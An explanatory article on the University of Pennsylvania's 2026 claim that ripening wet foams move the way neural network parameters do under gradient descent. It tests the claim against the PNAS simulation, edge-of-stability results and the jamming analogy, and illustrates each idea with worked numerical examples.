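# Foam dynamics and deep learning: the University of Pennsylvania finding and its evidence

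## What Penn announced, and the ideas needed to judge it

A wet foam is a mass of gas bubbles in enough liquid that the bubbles stay nearly round and barely press on one another. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI systems, trains a program by changing a very large set of adjustable numbers a little at a time until the program makes fewer mistakes. On 14 January 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's engineering school announced a similarity between the two. According to Penn Engineering's *Physics of Foam Strangely Resembles AI Training* (2026), the bubbles in a foam never settle down, and their motion mathematically resembles the way the numbers in an AI system change during training.

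The research had come out two months earlier in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In *Slow relaxation and landscape-driven dynamics in viscous ripening foams*, Thirumalaiswamy, Rodríguez-Cruz and colleagues (2025) simulated a wet foam on a computer and tracked its bubbles. The paper's evidence about foam comes from simulation. The other two team members, Robert Riggleman and John Crocker, are professors of chemical and biomolecular engineering at Penn and the paper's senior authors.

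### Resemblance, or the same mathematics

Penn Engineering words its main claim mildly, saying that the motion of the bubbles "resembles" deep learning and "mirrors" the adjustment of an AI system's numbers. Crocker found it striking that foams and AI systems "appear to follow the same mathematical principles", and added that the reason is still an open question. Later, the page makes a stronger claim, that "the same mathematics that explains why deep learning works" turns out to describe foams, and Crocker asks why "the mathematics of deep learning accurately characterizes foams". Penn Today, the university's news site, shortened the story to a two-minute read and kept the stronger wording.

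News sites repeated the claim, so any overstatement did not start with them. SciTechDaily ran the subheading "Foam and AI Share the Same Mathematics". ScienceBlog wrote that a framework borrowed from deep learning had finally made sense of the bubbles' motion. Bell made the strong claim in the headline, *Scientists have found foam bubbles follow the same maths as AI*, but was more careful in the article ("looks a lot like deep learning").

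The difference matters because the two claims need different evidence. To show a resemblance, researchers have to measure both systems and find the same pattern. To show that the mathematics is the same, they have to write down the equation for each system and match the two term by term. Neither step is needed for a looser analogy that helps a scientist think of a new question.

Bell also reported that the team had checked "real foam data" against the older theory. Crocker mentioned discrepancies that the group began to see nearly 20 years ago, but did not specify in the announcement where those data came from. The 2025 paper, however, uses simulated bubbles.

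### Three years of revisions

The study was three years old when Penn announced it, and for most of that time the authors were asking a question about glass. Thirumalaiswamy, Riggleman and Crocker (2023) posted a first version of *The emergence of soft-glassy mechanics in simulated foams* as a preprint in January 2023. They wanted to explain behaviors that foams share with emulsions, living cells and other soft materials. These materials tend to rearrange in sudden bursts, and they recover slowly after a disturbance. Their stiffness also rises as a small fixed power of the frequency at which they are shaken, which physicists call power-law rheology. A talk in March 2023, *The emergence of soft-glassy dynamics in foams*, covered the same subject.

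That preprint never mentions deep learning. It does extend beyond foam to living cells, and it cites an earlier work from the same group on emulsions and stock prices.

By March 2024, Crocker, Thirumalaiswamy and Riggleman no longer accepted the comparison with glass. In a talk titled *Ripening foams are not really analogous to glasses*, they told a meeting of the American Physical Society that the foam's behaviour is "distinctly different from that in glasses". The talk's abstract also doesn't mention deep learning.

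The PNAS paper continues the 2024 argument under a new title and with a fourth author, Clary Rodríguez-Cruz. The terms "deep learning" and "neural network" do not appear in its abstract. The closest it comes is in the last sentence, where Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues describe the states that a foam passes through as "flatter and smoother" than those of a well-annealed glass, one that has had time to settle. Deep learning researchers also use the word "flatness", and the announcement relies on it, but the comparison in the abstract is between foam and glass.

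In an invited talk to the American Physical Society in 2026, *The Distinctive Dynamics of Biological Networks and Foams Resemble Deep Learning*, Crocker made a claim that is narrower than the headlines and easier to test. Crocker said that foams, deep learning systems and a layer of protein fibres in living cells all show the same statistical signs in the way they move. A toy model appears to reproduce those signs. In it, a point moves downhill while random kicks push it sideways, and the kicks are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are far more common than a bell curve would allow. Crocker cites the PNAS paper for the foam part of the claim. For the deep learning part, the abstract refers to "computational studies" but lists no publication, so checking that part requires measurements of neural networks from elsewhere.

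### What a foam is and why it ripens

The shape of the bubbles in a foam depends on how much liquid it contains. When there is little liquid, the bubbles press together into many-sided shapes separated by thin films, as *Foam coarsening under a steady shear* describes. With more liquid, they become nearly spherical. In the 2023 preprint, Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues modelled about 1,000 soft spheres filling 75% of the available volume. This is just above the jamming point, the density at which bubbles first hold one another in place.

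Surface tension raises the pressure of the gas in a bubble. This extra pressure, called the Laplace pressure, is proportional to the surface tension divided by the bubble's radius, so a bubble half as wide has twice as much. Gas therefore seeps from small bubbles into large ones, which grow while the small ones shrink until they vanish. This process is called ripening, coarsening or Ostwald ripening.

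In the simulation, some gas passes directly between touching bubbles, at a rate proportional to their contact area and to the difference between the inverses of their radii. The rest passes through the surrounding liquid, at a rate that depends on how each bubble's size compares with the average. The total volume of gas stays constant.

An undisturbed foam would hardly move without ripening. Heat makes the molecules in a warm liquid jostle one another, but bubbles are far too large for heat to shift them, as *Slow viscoelastic relaxation and aging in aqueous foam* points out. Bubbles move because ripening makes some of them swell and others shrink, which unbalances the forces between neighbours.

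### Configuration space and the energy landscape

Three numbers describe the position of one bubble: how far along, how far across and how high it is. Describing the positions of 1,000 bubbles therefore takes 3,000 numbers. Physicists treat these numbers as the coordinates of a single point, which moves whenever any bubble moves. The 3,000-dimensional space containing this point is called the foam's configuration space.

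Distance in 3,000 dimensions follows the rule of Pythagoras, so it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every coordinate. If each of the 1,000 bubbles moves 0.1 of a unit in any direction, the squares add up to 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, and the point moves about 3.2 units. A bubble that vanishes during ripening would remove three dimensions, so Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues freeze its last position to keep the number of dimensions the same.

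Each arrangement of the bubbles also stores some energy, because bubbles that press on one another push back like springs. In the simulated foam, two bubbles with radii $a_i$ and $a_j$, whose centres are a distance $r$ apart, store the energy

$$V = \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r}{a_i + a_j}\right)^2$$

if they overlap, and none if they do not. The constant $\epsilon$ sets the scale. Two bubbles of radius 1 with their centres 1.8 apart store 0.005$\epsilon$. The sum over all pairs gives the energy of the foam. If that energy is the height of the ground at each point of configuration space, the result is a terrain with hills, ridges and valleys: the energy landscape. *Exploring energy landscapes experimentally via hyper-dimensional tracking in a ripening emulsion*, an abstract for another physics talk, likens it to the country around river canyons.

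The terrain changes as the foam ripens, because the formula depends on the bubbles' radii. If gas passes between the two bubbles above until one has a radius of 1.2 and the other has shrunk to about 0.65, their stored energy falls to roughly 0.0003$\epsilon$, though neither centre has moved.

People often picture such a system as a boulder rolling downhill. It is more accurate to let one boulder stand for the entire foam than to treat each bubble as a boulder that drops into its own valley, as Penn Engineering did. A single bubble has no valley of its own, because the energy of its position depends entirely on where its neighbours are.

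Physicists also use the boulder picture for glass, a solid whose atoms have no regular pattern. Deeper valleys exist elsewhere in the glass's landscape, but the ridges in between are too high for it to cross, so it stays in a disordered arrangement. The Penn group rejects this account for ripening wet foams. Researchers had long assumed that foams work the same way as glass, which would explain why a heap of shaving cream keeps its shape.

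### A neural network as a point on a landscape

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its parameters are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. A small network may have a million parameters, and a large network may have hundreds of billions. As with the bubbles, the full list of values is one point in a space, here with one dimension per parameter.

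Training needs a score. The loss is a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data, and every point in parameter space has one. With loss as height, the space becomes the loss landscape. Gradient descent is a way to get down it. At each step the computer works out the direction in which the loss falls fastest and moves the parameters a short way along it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

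Here $\theta$ is the list of parameters, $\nabla L$ is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and $\eta$ is the step size. With one parameter $x$ and a loss of $x^2$, the slope is $2x$. If $x$ starts at 3 and the step size is 0.1, the first step moves it to 2.4, the second to 1.92, and so on towards the minimum at zero.

With real data, calculating the exact slope takes a lot of computation because it depends on every training example. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the slope from a random sample at each step. With 50,000 examples, the computer might draw 100, estimate the slope from those, take the step and draw another 100. Each estimate is a little wrong in a different way from the last, so the point jitters as it descends.

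Physicists have also compared this process with glass. *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks* (2024) starts from the similarities between networks and glasses, which both have many degrees of freedom and make a noisy descent over a landscape with a complicated shape. A ripening foam fits the same description fairly well, if ripening counts as the noise. So moving downhill on a high-dimensional landscape does not alone show that a foam is more like a network than like a glass. The case for the Penn parallel has to rest on which parts of the landscape each system crosses and the shape of its path.

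### Sharp and flat ground

The most important detail of the terrain is its curvature. Near the bottom of a valley, a move of length $d$ in a direction with curvature $\lambda$ raises the height by $\lambda d^2/2$. A move of 0.1 therefore raises the height by 0.05 where the curvature is 10, but by only 0.0005 where it is 0.1.

In many dimensions, the curvature varies with direction. The Hessian matrix describes it fully, using a table of second derivatives with one row and one column per dimension (3,000 by 3,000 for the foam). The eigenvalues of this matrix are the curvatures along its principal directions. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness, and a region is flat if its sharpness is low. A flat region in this sense can still be steep, like a long, even hillside with almost no curvature.

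One can compute sharpness the same way for a foam and a network, so it is a good candidate for a real comparison. Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues estimated the largest eigenvalue for their foam in an appendix to the preprint, but they did so because it limits how long a time step the simulation can take before its errors grow.

Flatness is central to the announcement because Riggleman told Penn Engineering that staying on flatter ground is what allows AI models to generalise, or perform well on data they did not train on. Many researchers agree, but IAIFI, an American institute for AI and fundamental physics, places the issue within one of the most contentious debates in deep learning. The "mathematics that explains why deep learning works" is therefore less settled than the phrase implies.

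### How to measure a wandering path

The usual measure of wandering is the mean squared displacement, which is the average of the squared distances the bubbles move in a given time. If three bubbles move 1, 2 and 3 units, the squares are 1, 4 and 9, and the mean squared displacement is about 4.7. The calculation works equally well on the parameters of a network.

Physicists study how this number grows with time. Someone who takes 100 steps of one metre, each in a random direction, has on average a squared displacement of 100, and so ends up about 10 metres from the start. The squared displacement grows in proportion to time, which is called ordinary diffusion. Someone who walks straight ahead ends up 100 metres away, with a squared displacement of 10,000. It grows as the square of time, and physicists call the motion ballistic. Super-diffusion is any wandering in which the squared displacement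 grows faster than in proportion to time. If it grows as time to the power of 1.5, for example, 100 steps give a squared displacement of 1,000 and a distance of about 32 metres. The walker still meanders, but tends to keep going the same way for longer than in a random walk.

A shared power is only limited evidence of a shared cause. For example, a speck of pollen in water and a gambler's running total on a fair coin both follow the rule for ordinary diffusion, but for unrelated reasons.

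Fractal dimension measures the shape of a path, regardless of speed. Reaching a town twice as far away takes twice as much walking on a straight road, but about 2.5 times as much on a path with a fractal dimension of 1.33, because the longer route has larger bends as well as more of the small ones. A purely random walk has a dimension of 2, so going twice as far takes four times as much walking. A path is fractal when the same rule holds over a wide range of distances, so that a short stretch, when enlarged, looks as winding as a long one.

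To find a foam's fractal dimension, Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues compared the squared straight-line distance between two points on its path through configuration space with the length of the path between them. If the squared distance grows as some power of the path length, the fractal dimension is 2 divided by that power. When the foam moves along the path at a steady speed, path length is proportional to time, so the same power describes how the mean squared displacement grows with time. The walker with a power of 1.5 therefore follows a path of dimension 2/1.5, or about 1.33.

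## The equation of motion of a foam compared with gradient descent

The overlap energy gives the landscape its height, and its slope gives the force on each bubble. Both come from the bubble model, which the physicist Douglas Durian introduced in 1995, as *The Jamming Perspective on Wet Foams* (2011) recounts. The model ignores the detailed shape of the liquid films. Two overlapping bubbles with radii $a_i$ and $a_j$, whose centres are a distance $r_{ij}$ apart, push each other away with a force

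$$F_{ij} = \frac{\epsilon}{a_i + a_j}\left(1 - \frac{r_{ij}}{a_i + a_j}\right)$$

Two bubbles of radius 1 with their centres 1.8 apart push with a force of 0.05$\epsilon$. The force shrinks to zero as they separate.

By Newton's second law, a bubble's mass times its acceleration equals the push of its neighbours minus the drag of the liquid. A bubble has hardly any mass, so the model sets the mass to zero, and push and drag then have to balance at every instant. If the drag is $\xi$ times the velocity, the whole foam obeys

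$$\xi \frac{d\mathbf{r}}{dt} = -\nabla U$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the foam's point in configuration space and $U$ is its total overlap energy. The force now sets a bubble's velocity instead of its acceleration, so a bubble stops as soon as the forces on it cancel. Physicists call such motion overdamped, which suggests a very sticky liquid. Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues point out that in their model it comes from the missing mass, so the equation holds even when the damping factor $\xi$ is small.

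The Pennsylvania researchers simplified the drag law to save computing time. In Durian's original model, according to *Attraction-induced jamming in the flow of foam through a channel* (2016), drag acts between overlapping bubbles in proportion to their relative velocity. *Coarsening and mechanics in the bubble model for wet foams* (2017) instead bases drag on a bubble's velocity relative to the average of its neighbours. Under either rule, each bubble's velocity depends on the velocities of others. With Durian's original drag, a foam that is not ripening still loses energy whenever its bubbles slide past one another, but it no longer follows the path of steepest descent, so the exact match with gradient descent depends on the simpler drag law.

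### Matching the terms

A computer cannot follow continuous motion, so it advances the foam in short time steps of length $dt$. In each one, the position changes by the velocity times $dt$. Below it is the rule for training a network:

$$\mathbf{r} \leftarrow \mathbf{r} - \frac{dt}{\xi}\,\nabla U$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L$$

The bubble coordinates $\mathbf{r}$ correspond to the parameters $\theta$, the energy $U$ to the loss $L$, and $dt/\xi$ to the step size, or learning rate, $\eta$. Weaker drag therefore has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

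This mathematical identity is true, but it holds for anything that moves against simple drag with negligible inertia, such as a marble sinking to the bottom of a bowl of honey. Manacorda and Zamponi (2022), in *Gradient descent dynamics and the jamming transition in infinite dimensions*, had already written down the same equation for soft spheres four years before Penn's announcement and called it "gradient descent equations". So any discovery must lie in how a foam moves over its particular landscape, not in the identity alone.

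The time step also means something different in the two systems. A real foam moves continuously, and $dt$ exists only in the simulation, so halving it should give the same path slightly more accurately. Mathematicians call this continuous limit gradient flow. A network's training consists only of discrete steps, and halving $\eta$ can lead the network to different weights.

### Three bubbles in a row

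In a simple example, three bubbles of radius 1 sit in a row, and the energy scale $\epsilon$ is 1. The outer two are fixed at positions 0 and 3, and the middle one can slide between them. While the middle bubble overlaps both neighbours, the slope of the energy at its position $x$ is $0.5(x - 1.5)$, so the minimum is halfway between them, at 1.5.

If the middle bubble starts at 1.2 and $dt/\xi = 0.1$, the slope is −0.15 and the first step moves the bubble by 0.015, to 1.215. The slope is then −0.1425, and the second step moves the bubble to about 1.229. Each step closes 5% of the remaining gap to 1.5. The bubble reaches 1.32 after ten steps and 1.48 after fifty, while the energy falls from 0.085 towards 0.0625. Training a network with a single parameter and a loss of this shape would produce the same numbers.

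As the foam ripens, gas passes from the right-hand neighbour to the left-hand one until their radii are 0.648 and 1.2 respectively. The total volume is unchanged, because 0.648³ + 1.2³ = 1³ + 1³ = 2. But the minimum has moved to about 1.66, so a bubble that was at rest at 1.5 is now on a slope of −0.09 and starts to move again.

At 1.5, the change in radii alone lowers the energy from 0.0625 to 0.0547, and the slide to 1.66 lowers it further, to 0.0476. For a whole foam, the two contributions add up:

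$$\frac{dU}{dt} = -\frac{1}{\xi}\,|\nabla U|^2 + \sum_i \frac{\partial U}{\partial a_i}\frac{da_i}{dt}$$

The first term describes the descent and is never positive. The second describes the effect of ripening. When a network is trained on all its data with very small steps, only the first term applies, because the loss function stays the same.

### Ripening is not sampling noise

The flow of gas between bubbles, called ripening, changes the shape of $U$ rather than following its slope, while a separate process moves the foam down that slope. In the Penn simulations, the bubbles' relaxation time is typically between a thousandth and a millionth of the ripening time.

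SGD keeps a network moving through random errors in its estimate of the slope, which average out to zero over many samples. Ripening is not random, and its effects accumulate as the large bubble keeps growing and the minimum keeps shifting.

Anand, Zhang and Martiniani (2025) also ran SGD on spheres in *Emergent universal long-range structure in random-organizing systems*. They gave equal-sized particles an overlap energy that includes the bubble model's as a special case. At each step, the computer picked some of the overlapping pairs at random and moved only those. They note that moving all the overlapping pairs at once is noiseless gradient descent. The Penn simulation corresponds to this noiseless version, since every bubble moves at every step.

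In the three-bubble example, suppose the middle bubble is at 1.5, its neighbours are back at radius 1, and the computer picks one of the two contacts at random each time. The bubble moves 0.0125 to the right if the computer picks the left contact and 0.0125 to the left if it picks the right contact, so it jitters around 1.5 for ever. In the ripening foam, the middle bubble instead slides to 1.66 and would stay there if the gas stopped flowing.

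In a dense packing, either random selection or ripening can keep the motion going. Anand and colleagues found that above a critical density their SGD particles never come to rest, because clearing some overlaps creates others. Manacorda and Zamponi describe dense spheres with neither mechanism, whose energy falls ever more slowly towards a value above zero. The observation that bubbles "never settle" therefore doesn't show whether they are subject to noise like that of SGD.

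A foam also has no equivalent of the new data on which engineers test a trained network. It has only an energy, with no separate test score, so even if it did tend towards flat regions of its energy landscape, it would not be generalising to anything.

### Momentum and adaptive steps

Many networks do not train by the plain rule at all. With momentum, the computer keeps a running velocity $v$ and updates it before each move:

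$$v \leftarrow \beta v - \nabla L, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta v$$

The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old velocity carries over. *Optimizers for Stabilizing Likelihood-free Inference* (De Luca, Nachman and colleagues, 2025) shows that $1 - \beta$ acts as friction. In physical terms, momentum gives the moving point a mass, which the bubble model leaves out.

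If the bubble starts at 1.2 again with the same step size but with $\beta = 0.9$, it passes 1.5 on the eighth step and then swings back. Plain descent has only reached 1.30 by then and never passes 1.5.

Adam, a widely used optimiser (the rule that turns slopes into steps), also scales the step for each parameter by the recent size of that parameter's slope. In a foam, this would mean a separate, constantly changing drag for every coordinate of every bubble. Large language models are usually trained with a variant called AdamW, according to *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The equation that matches a foam term by term therefore describes the textbook version of training rather than the method used for most current chatbots.

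De Luca and colleagues still describe the standard optimisers as friction-dominated, so the broad physical picture holds. But a network can also be trained without friction. Their own optimiser conserves energy, and it did better than Adam on the particle physics tasks they tried.

### How long a step can be

If the steps are too long, both systems become unstable. In the three-bubble example, the curvature is 0.5, and each step multiplies the bubble's distance from 1.5 by $1 - 0.5\,(dt/\xi)$. With $dt/\xi = 0.1$, the factor is 0.95. With $dt/\xi = 4$, it is −1, so the bubble jumps from 1.2 to 1.8 and back without getting closer to 1.5. With $dt/\xi = 4.4$, it is −1.2, so the bubble moves from 1.2 to 1.86 and then to 1.07, getting farther from 1.5 with each step.

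In many dimensions, the direction with the largest curvature becomes unstable first, so the largest stable step size is 2 divided by that curvature, which is called the sharpness. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl whose curvatures are 20 and 1. Gradient descent reaches the bottom with a step size of 0.09 but diverges along the steeper direction with a step size of 0.11, even though that step size would be stable along the other direction.

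Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues derive the same limit for their foam, $dt \le 2\xi/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpness of the energy landscape. Above this limit, the simulated motion would be a numerical artefact. They found sharpness values of roughly 1 to 10, which allows $dt/\xi$ up to 0.2. They used 0.1, and less when the drag was strong, so $dt/\xi$ times the sharpness was at most 1, half the limit. They also checked that shorter steps gave the same results.

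### Networks that train at the limit

People who train networks want to reach a low loss quickly and don't need to follow an accurate path to it. Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on the full data and found that the sharpness kept rising until it reached the stability limit, $2/\eta$, then hovered there or just above. In this regime, which they called the edge of stability, the loss goes up and down from one step to the next but still falls over longer periods.

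The step size limits the sharpness. In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained with a step size of 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off near 200, then cut the step size to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started to climb towards the new limit of 300. When they trained an image network with steps so small that they did not limit the sharpness, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Nobody has fully explained the rise. Taking small enough steps keeps the sharpness below the limit, but training is slower. In one comparison, it took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

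The Penn foam has no counterpart to this feedback. The curvature of a contact in the bubble model is $\epsilon/(a_i + a_j)^2$, so it changes as the bubbles ripen but does not depend on the time step.

The three-bubble example suggests why a network at the edge of stability doesn't diverge. With $dt/\xi = 4.4$, the bubble's overshoot grows only until the bubble loses contact with one neighbour at a time. The curvature then halves, and the bubble ends up jumping between about 0.89 and 2.11. The jumps stay bounded because the curvature is lower further out. Network training avoids divergence for a related reason, but it also makes progress.

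In a valley that is narrow at one end and wide at the other, a point that swings from wall to wall has a higher average loss where the valley is narrow. The downhill direction on both walls therefore points slightly towards the wide end. The swings to the left and right cancel, but the small movements towards the wide end add up, so the point moves towards flatter ground. There the swings die down, the sharpness starts to rise again, and the cycle repeats.

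In 2025, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this mechanism into an equation for the path that remains after averaging out the swings, which they call the central flow. With one unstable direction, it is

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

Here $w$ is the averaged list of parameters, $S$ is the sharpness and $\sigma^2$ is the mean squared size of the swings. The central flow sets $\sigma^2$ to the only value that keeps the sharpness at $2/\eta$. The derivation is informal, but its predictions are good. In a test on an image network, the central flow stayed close to the actual path, while gradient flow drifted away once training reached the edge of stability.

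While a network trained on all its data stays below the edge of stability, it closely follows the same equation as a foam that has stopped ripening. At the edge, it follows a different equation, with a sharpness term that the foam's equation lacks. This difference is a more serious problem for the claim of identical mathematics than the differences in noise, because it remains even when the network has no noise.

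Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that in SGD, which trains on random samples, the ordinary sharpness levels off below $2/\eta$, and lower still for smaller samples. The curvature of each sample's own loss along the step that sample produces settles at $2/\eta$ when averaged over samples.

Language models also often train at an edge. Cai and colleagues checked more than 3,000 saved states from over 100 training runs, with models of up to 787 million parameters. They counted a model as at the edge if a slightly higher learning rate would make training diverge on a local, constant-curvature approximation of the loss. Models were often at the edge but left it when the learning rate became small enough or the samples were too small. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied Muon, a newer optimiser,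 without momentum. A generalised form of sharpness still levelled off in their models, the largest of which had a billion parameters.

### A loss function made of overlaps

Physicists found a closer formal link between spheres and networks in 2018, and it concerns the landscape itself. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, considered networks that sort inputs into two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The sign of the output $f$ is the network's answer. They required the answer to be right by a margin of ½, so each training example has a shortfall

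$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2} - yf$$

Before averaging over all examples, each example with a positive shortfall adds $\Delta^2/2$ to the loss, and the others add nothing. This is a version of the hinge loss. For an example with label +1, an output of 0.8 adds nothing, an output of 0.2 adds 0.045, and a wrong answer of −0.4 adds 0.405.

Soft spheres of radius $R$ whose centres are a distance $r$ apart have an overlap of $2R - r$. They store half its square if it is positive and nothing otherwise. The bubble model's energy has the same form, except that it divides the overlap by the sum of the radii. Geiger and colleagues call the loss and the energy "formally identical" and match them as follows:

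| Packed spheres | Network with hinge loss |
|---|---|
| Positions of the spheres | Parameters |
| A pair of spheres | A training example |
| Overlap of the pair | Shortfall on the example |
| Stored energy | Loss |
| Density | Training examples per parameter |

Fitting an example corresponds to separating two spheres. If there is enough room, the spheres can all fit without overlapping, and the energy is zero. Above a certain density they jam, and some overlaps remain. Geiger and colleagues looked for the same transition in networks with about 8,000 parameters and random training data. Training reached zero loss with fewer than about 2.8 examples per parameter but got stuck with more than about 2.9, and the number of examples with a shortfall jumped from zero to about 0.75 per parameter.

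On this simple account, large networks don't get trapped in bad minima because there are too few constraints to create them. The transition also affects how well a network handles new data. In *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) found that test error peaked at the transition, and that the peak disappeared if they stopped training early.

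### Where the jamming comparison fails

The landscapes differ even though the formula for the loss matches, because the shortfall depends on the parameters in a far more complicated way than a distance depends on two positions. When two touching spheres slide sideways past each other, the distance between their centres always grows, which relieves the overlap. Contacts must block every such motion, so spheres jam with as many contacts as there are coordinates. In a network, a similar sideways move can reduce or increase the shortfall. Networks can therefore jam with fewer constraints than parameters, as packings of ellipses do, leaving many flat directions.

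The details of the transition also differ. Close to jamming, the number of pairs of spheres separated by a tiny gap follows a power law, and so does the number of training examples that clear the margin by a tiny amount. The exponent is about 0.41 for spheres but about 0.2 for networks with the most common type of artificial neuron. Physicists classify transitions by such exponents, and by this test bubbles and deep networks belong to different classes.

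The loss function also affects whether the parameters stop moving. Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, which never quite reaches zero, however good the answers are. Geiger and colleagues compare it to a long-range force. The parameters of a large network trained with cross-entropy drift outwards indefinitely, whereas with the hinge loss they stop once every example is classified correctly by a set margin. The hinge loss worked about as well in practice, with error rates of 3.61% to 3.82% on a standard set of small images, against 3.72% for cross-entropy.

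The foam and neural networks may also be on opposite sides of the jamming transition. The Penn foam is just above jamming, so its bubbles always overlap. Geiger and colleagues note that networks generally have far more parameters than they need to fit their data, which puts them on the unjammed side. This was a fair description of image classifiers in 2018. Large language models may be different, since they train on far more text than they could reproduce exactly, but the jamming experiments did not include them.

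The mapping has no counterpart to ripening, in which some bubbles grow while others shrink. The margin of ½ takes the place of the sum of two bubbles' radii, and it stays fixed throughout training. Imitating a ripening foam would require giving each training example its own margin and slowly raising some margins while lowering others, which ordinary training does not do.

One working image network, CLAMP, does have radii that change. Zhang, Heeger and Martiniani (2025) trained it on unlabelled pictures in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning As Neural Manifold Packing*. CLAMP turns several altered copies of each picture into a cluster of points with a centre and a radius. The loss is the logarithm of a sum over overlapping clusters, and each term is the bubble model's energy up to a constant factor. The method performed about as well as the leading alternatives.

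The motion still differs from that of a foam. Gradient descent changes the network's parameters, and changing one parameter can move every cluster at once. The clusters also shrink because smaller clusters overlap less, whereas in a foam, gas that leaves one bubble must enter another.

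## What the computer simulations of foam found

The Penn group's first simulated foam had no drag. In *Understanding soft glassy materials using an energy landscape approach*, Hwang, Riggleman and Crocker (2016) modelled soft spherical bubbles that slowly changed size as gas passed between them, and whose movement was determined only by the stored energy. The PNAS paper uses a later version of this model with drag added.

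The computer repeatedly let a little gas pass between the bubbles, then moved them to lower the foam's energy until it reached a minimum, where all the forces balanced. In *Simulations of Soft Glassy Matter with Ripening*, an earlier talk about the model, Hwang, Riggleman and Crocker called this relaxation quasi-static, meaning that the foam always has time to come to rest before the bubble sizes change again.

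Usually the minimum has shifted only slightly, and the foam shifts with it. Occasionally, though, the minimum disappears. An energy that depends on a single coordinate shows how this happens:

$$U(x) = \frac{x^4}{4} - \frac{x^2}{2} - fx$$

When $f = 0$, this terrain has two valleys, at −1 and 1, with a ridge between them. Suppose a point rests in the left-hand valley while $f$, which stands in for the bubble sizes, slowly rises. The bottom of the valley moves to about −0.88 when $f$ reaches 0.2, and to −0.79 at 0.3. Just above 0.385 the left-hand valley disappears, so a tiny increase in $f$ makes the point fall from about −0.58 to 1.15, about four times as far as it had moved until then.

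In a crowded foam, one such fall pushes on the neighbouring bubbles and can set off others in an avalanche. Hwang and colleagues found avalanches in their foam and showed that the foam's downhill path through configuration space was fractal. They traced the avalanches, the non-diffusive motion of the bubbles and the power-law rheology to the path's fractal dimension and how the energy varies along it.

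### The older account, in which bubbles hop between traps

The best-known version of the comparison with glass was soft glassy rheology, a model that Peter Sollich, François Lequeux, Pascal Hébraud and Michael Cates published in 1997. It divides a foam, paste or emulsion into many small regions, each stuck in an energy trap until a random jolt knocks it into a new trap of random depth. The share of traps with depth $E$ falls off as $e^{-E}$, so deep traps are rare. The average time to escape a trap grows as $e^{E/x}$, where $x$ is the strength of the jolts.

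Suppose $x$ is 1.2. Traps one unit deeper are 2.7 times rarer, but a region stays in each of them 2.3 times as long. Deep traps therefore account for almost as much of the total time as shallow ones, and the material relaxes on every timescale from very short to very long. As a result, its stiffness rises as the frequency to the power $x - 1$, here 0.2. At $x = 1$ the two effects cancel exactly. Below that value, the regions keep sinking into deeper traps as the material ages and never reach a steady state, which is how a glass behaves.

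The model's weak point is the source of the jolts. Heat causes them in an ordinary glass, but heat cannot move a bubble. Sollich and colleagues let $x$ stand for the combined disturbance from rearrangements elsewhere in the material, and researchers choose the value of $x$ to fit their data.

In Hwang and colleagues' simulations, foam showed power-law rheology without any jolts, just by moving downhill on a landscape that ripening kept changing. They suggested that a fractal landscape might also cause power-law rheology in many other soft materials. Both accounts lead to the same kind of power law, so researchers can't tell which is right by measuring stiffness. They have to find out whether the foam gets stuck in traps.

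### Adding drag

Real bubbles move through a liquid that resists them. *Soft glassy dynamics and rheology*, a 2020 talk, added this drag to the model, and the 2023 preprint describes the resulting simulation in detail.

Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues started each run with about 1,000 bubbles of very unequal sizes, with an average radius of about 0.65 in the model's units. They chose a mix of sizes that a foam without drag reaches by itself after ripening for a while. At every time step, the computer moved each bubble according to the balance of push and drag, and separately changed its volume $V_i$ by the ripening rule:

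$$\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -\alpha_1 \sum_j \left(\frac{1}{a_i} - \frac{1}{a_j}\right) A_{ij} \;-\; \alpha_2 \left(\frac{1}{a_i} - \frac{1}{\langle a \rangle}\right) a_i$$

The sum covers the bubbles that touch bubble $i$, $A_{ij}$ is the area of each contact, and $\langle a \rangle$ is the average radius. The first term describes gas passing directly between neighbours, and the second describes gas passing through the liquid. The constants $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ were 0.05 and 0.002. If a bubble of radius 0.65 touches one of radius 1.2, the first bracket is about 0.71, so the small bubble loses gas to the large one at a rate of 0.035 times their contact area. The simulation removed any bubble whose volume fell below zero.

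The team varied the damping factor $\xi$ and averaged its main measurements over four runs for each value. The effect of drag depends on the ratio of the foam's relaxation time to its ripening time, which the preprint calls a ripening Deborah number:

$$De = \frac{\xi\,\alpha_1}{\epsilon}$$

If the energy scale $\epsilon$ is 1, the typical range of this ratio, from a millionth to a thousandth, corresponds to values of $\xi$ from 0.00002 to 0.02.

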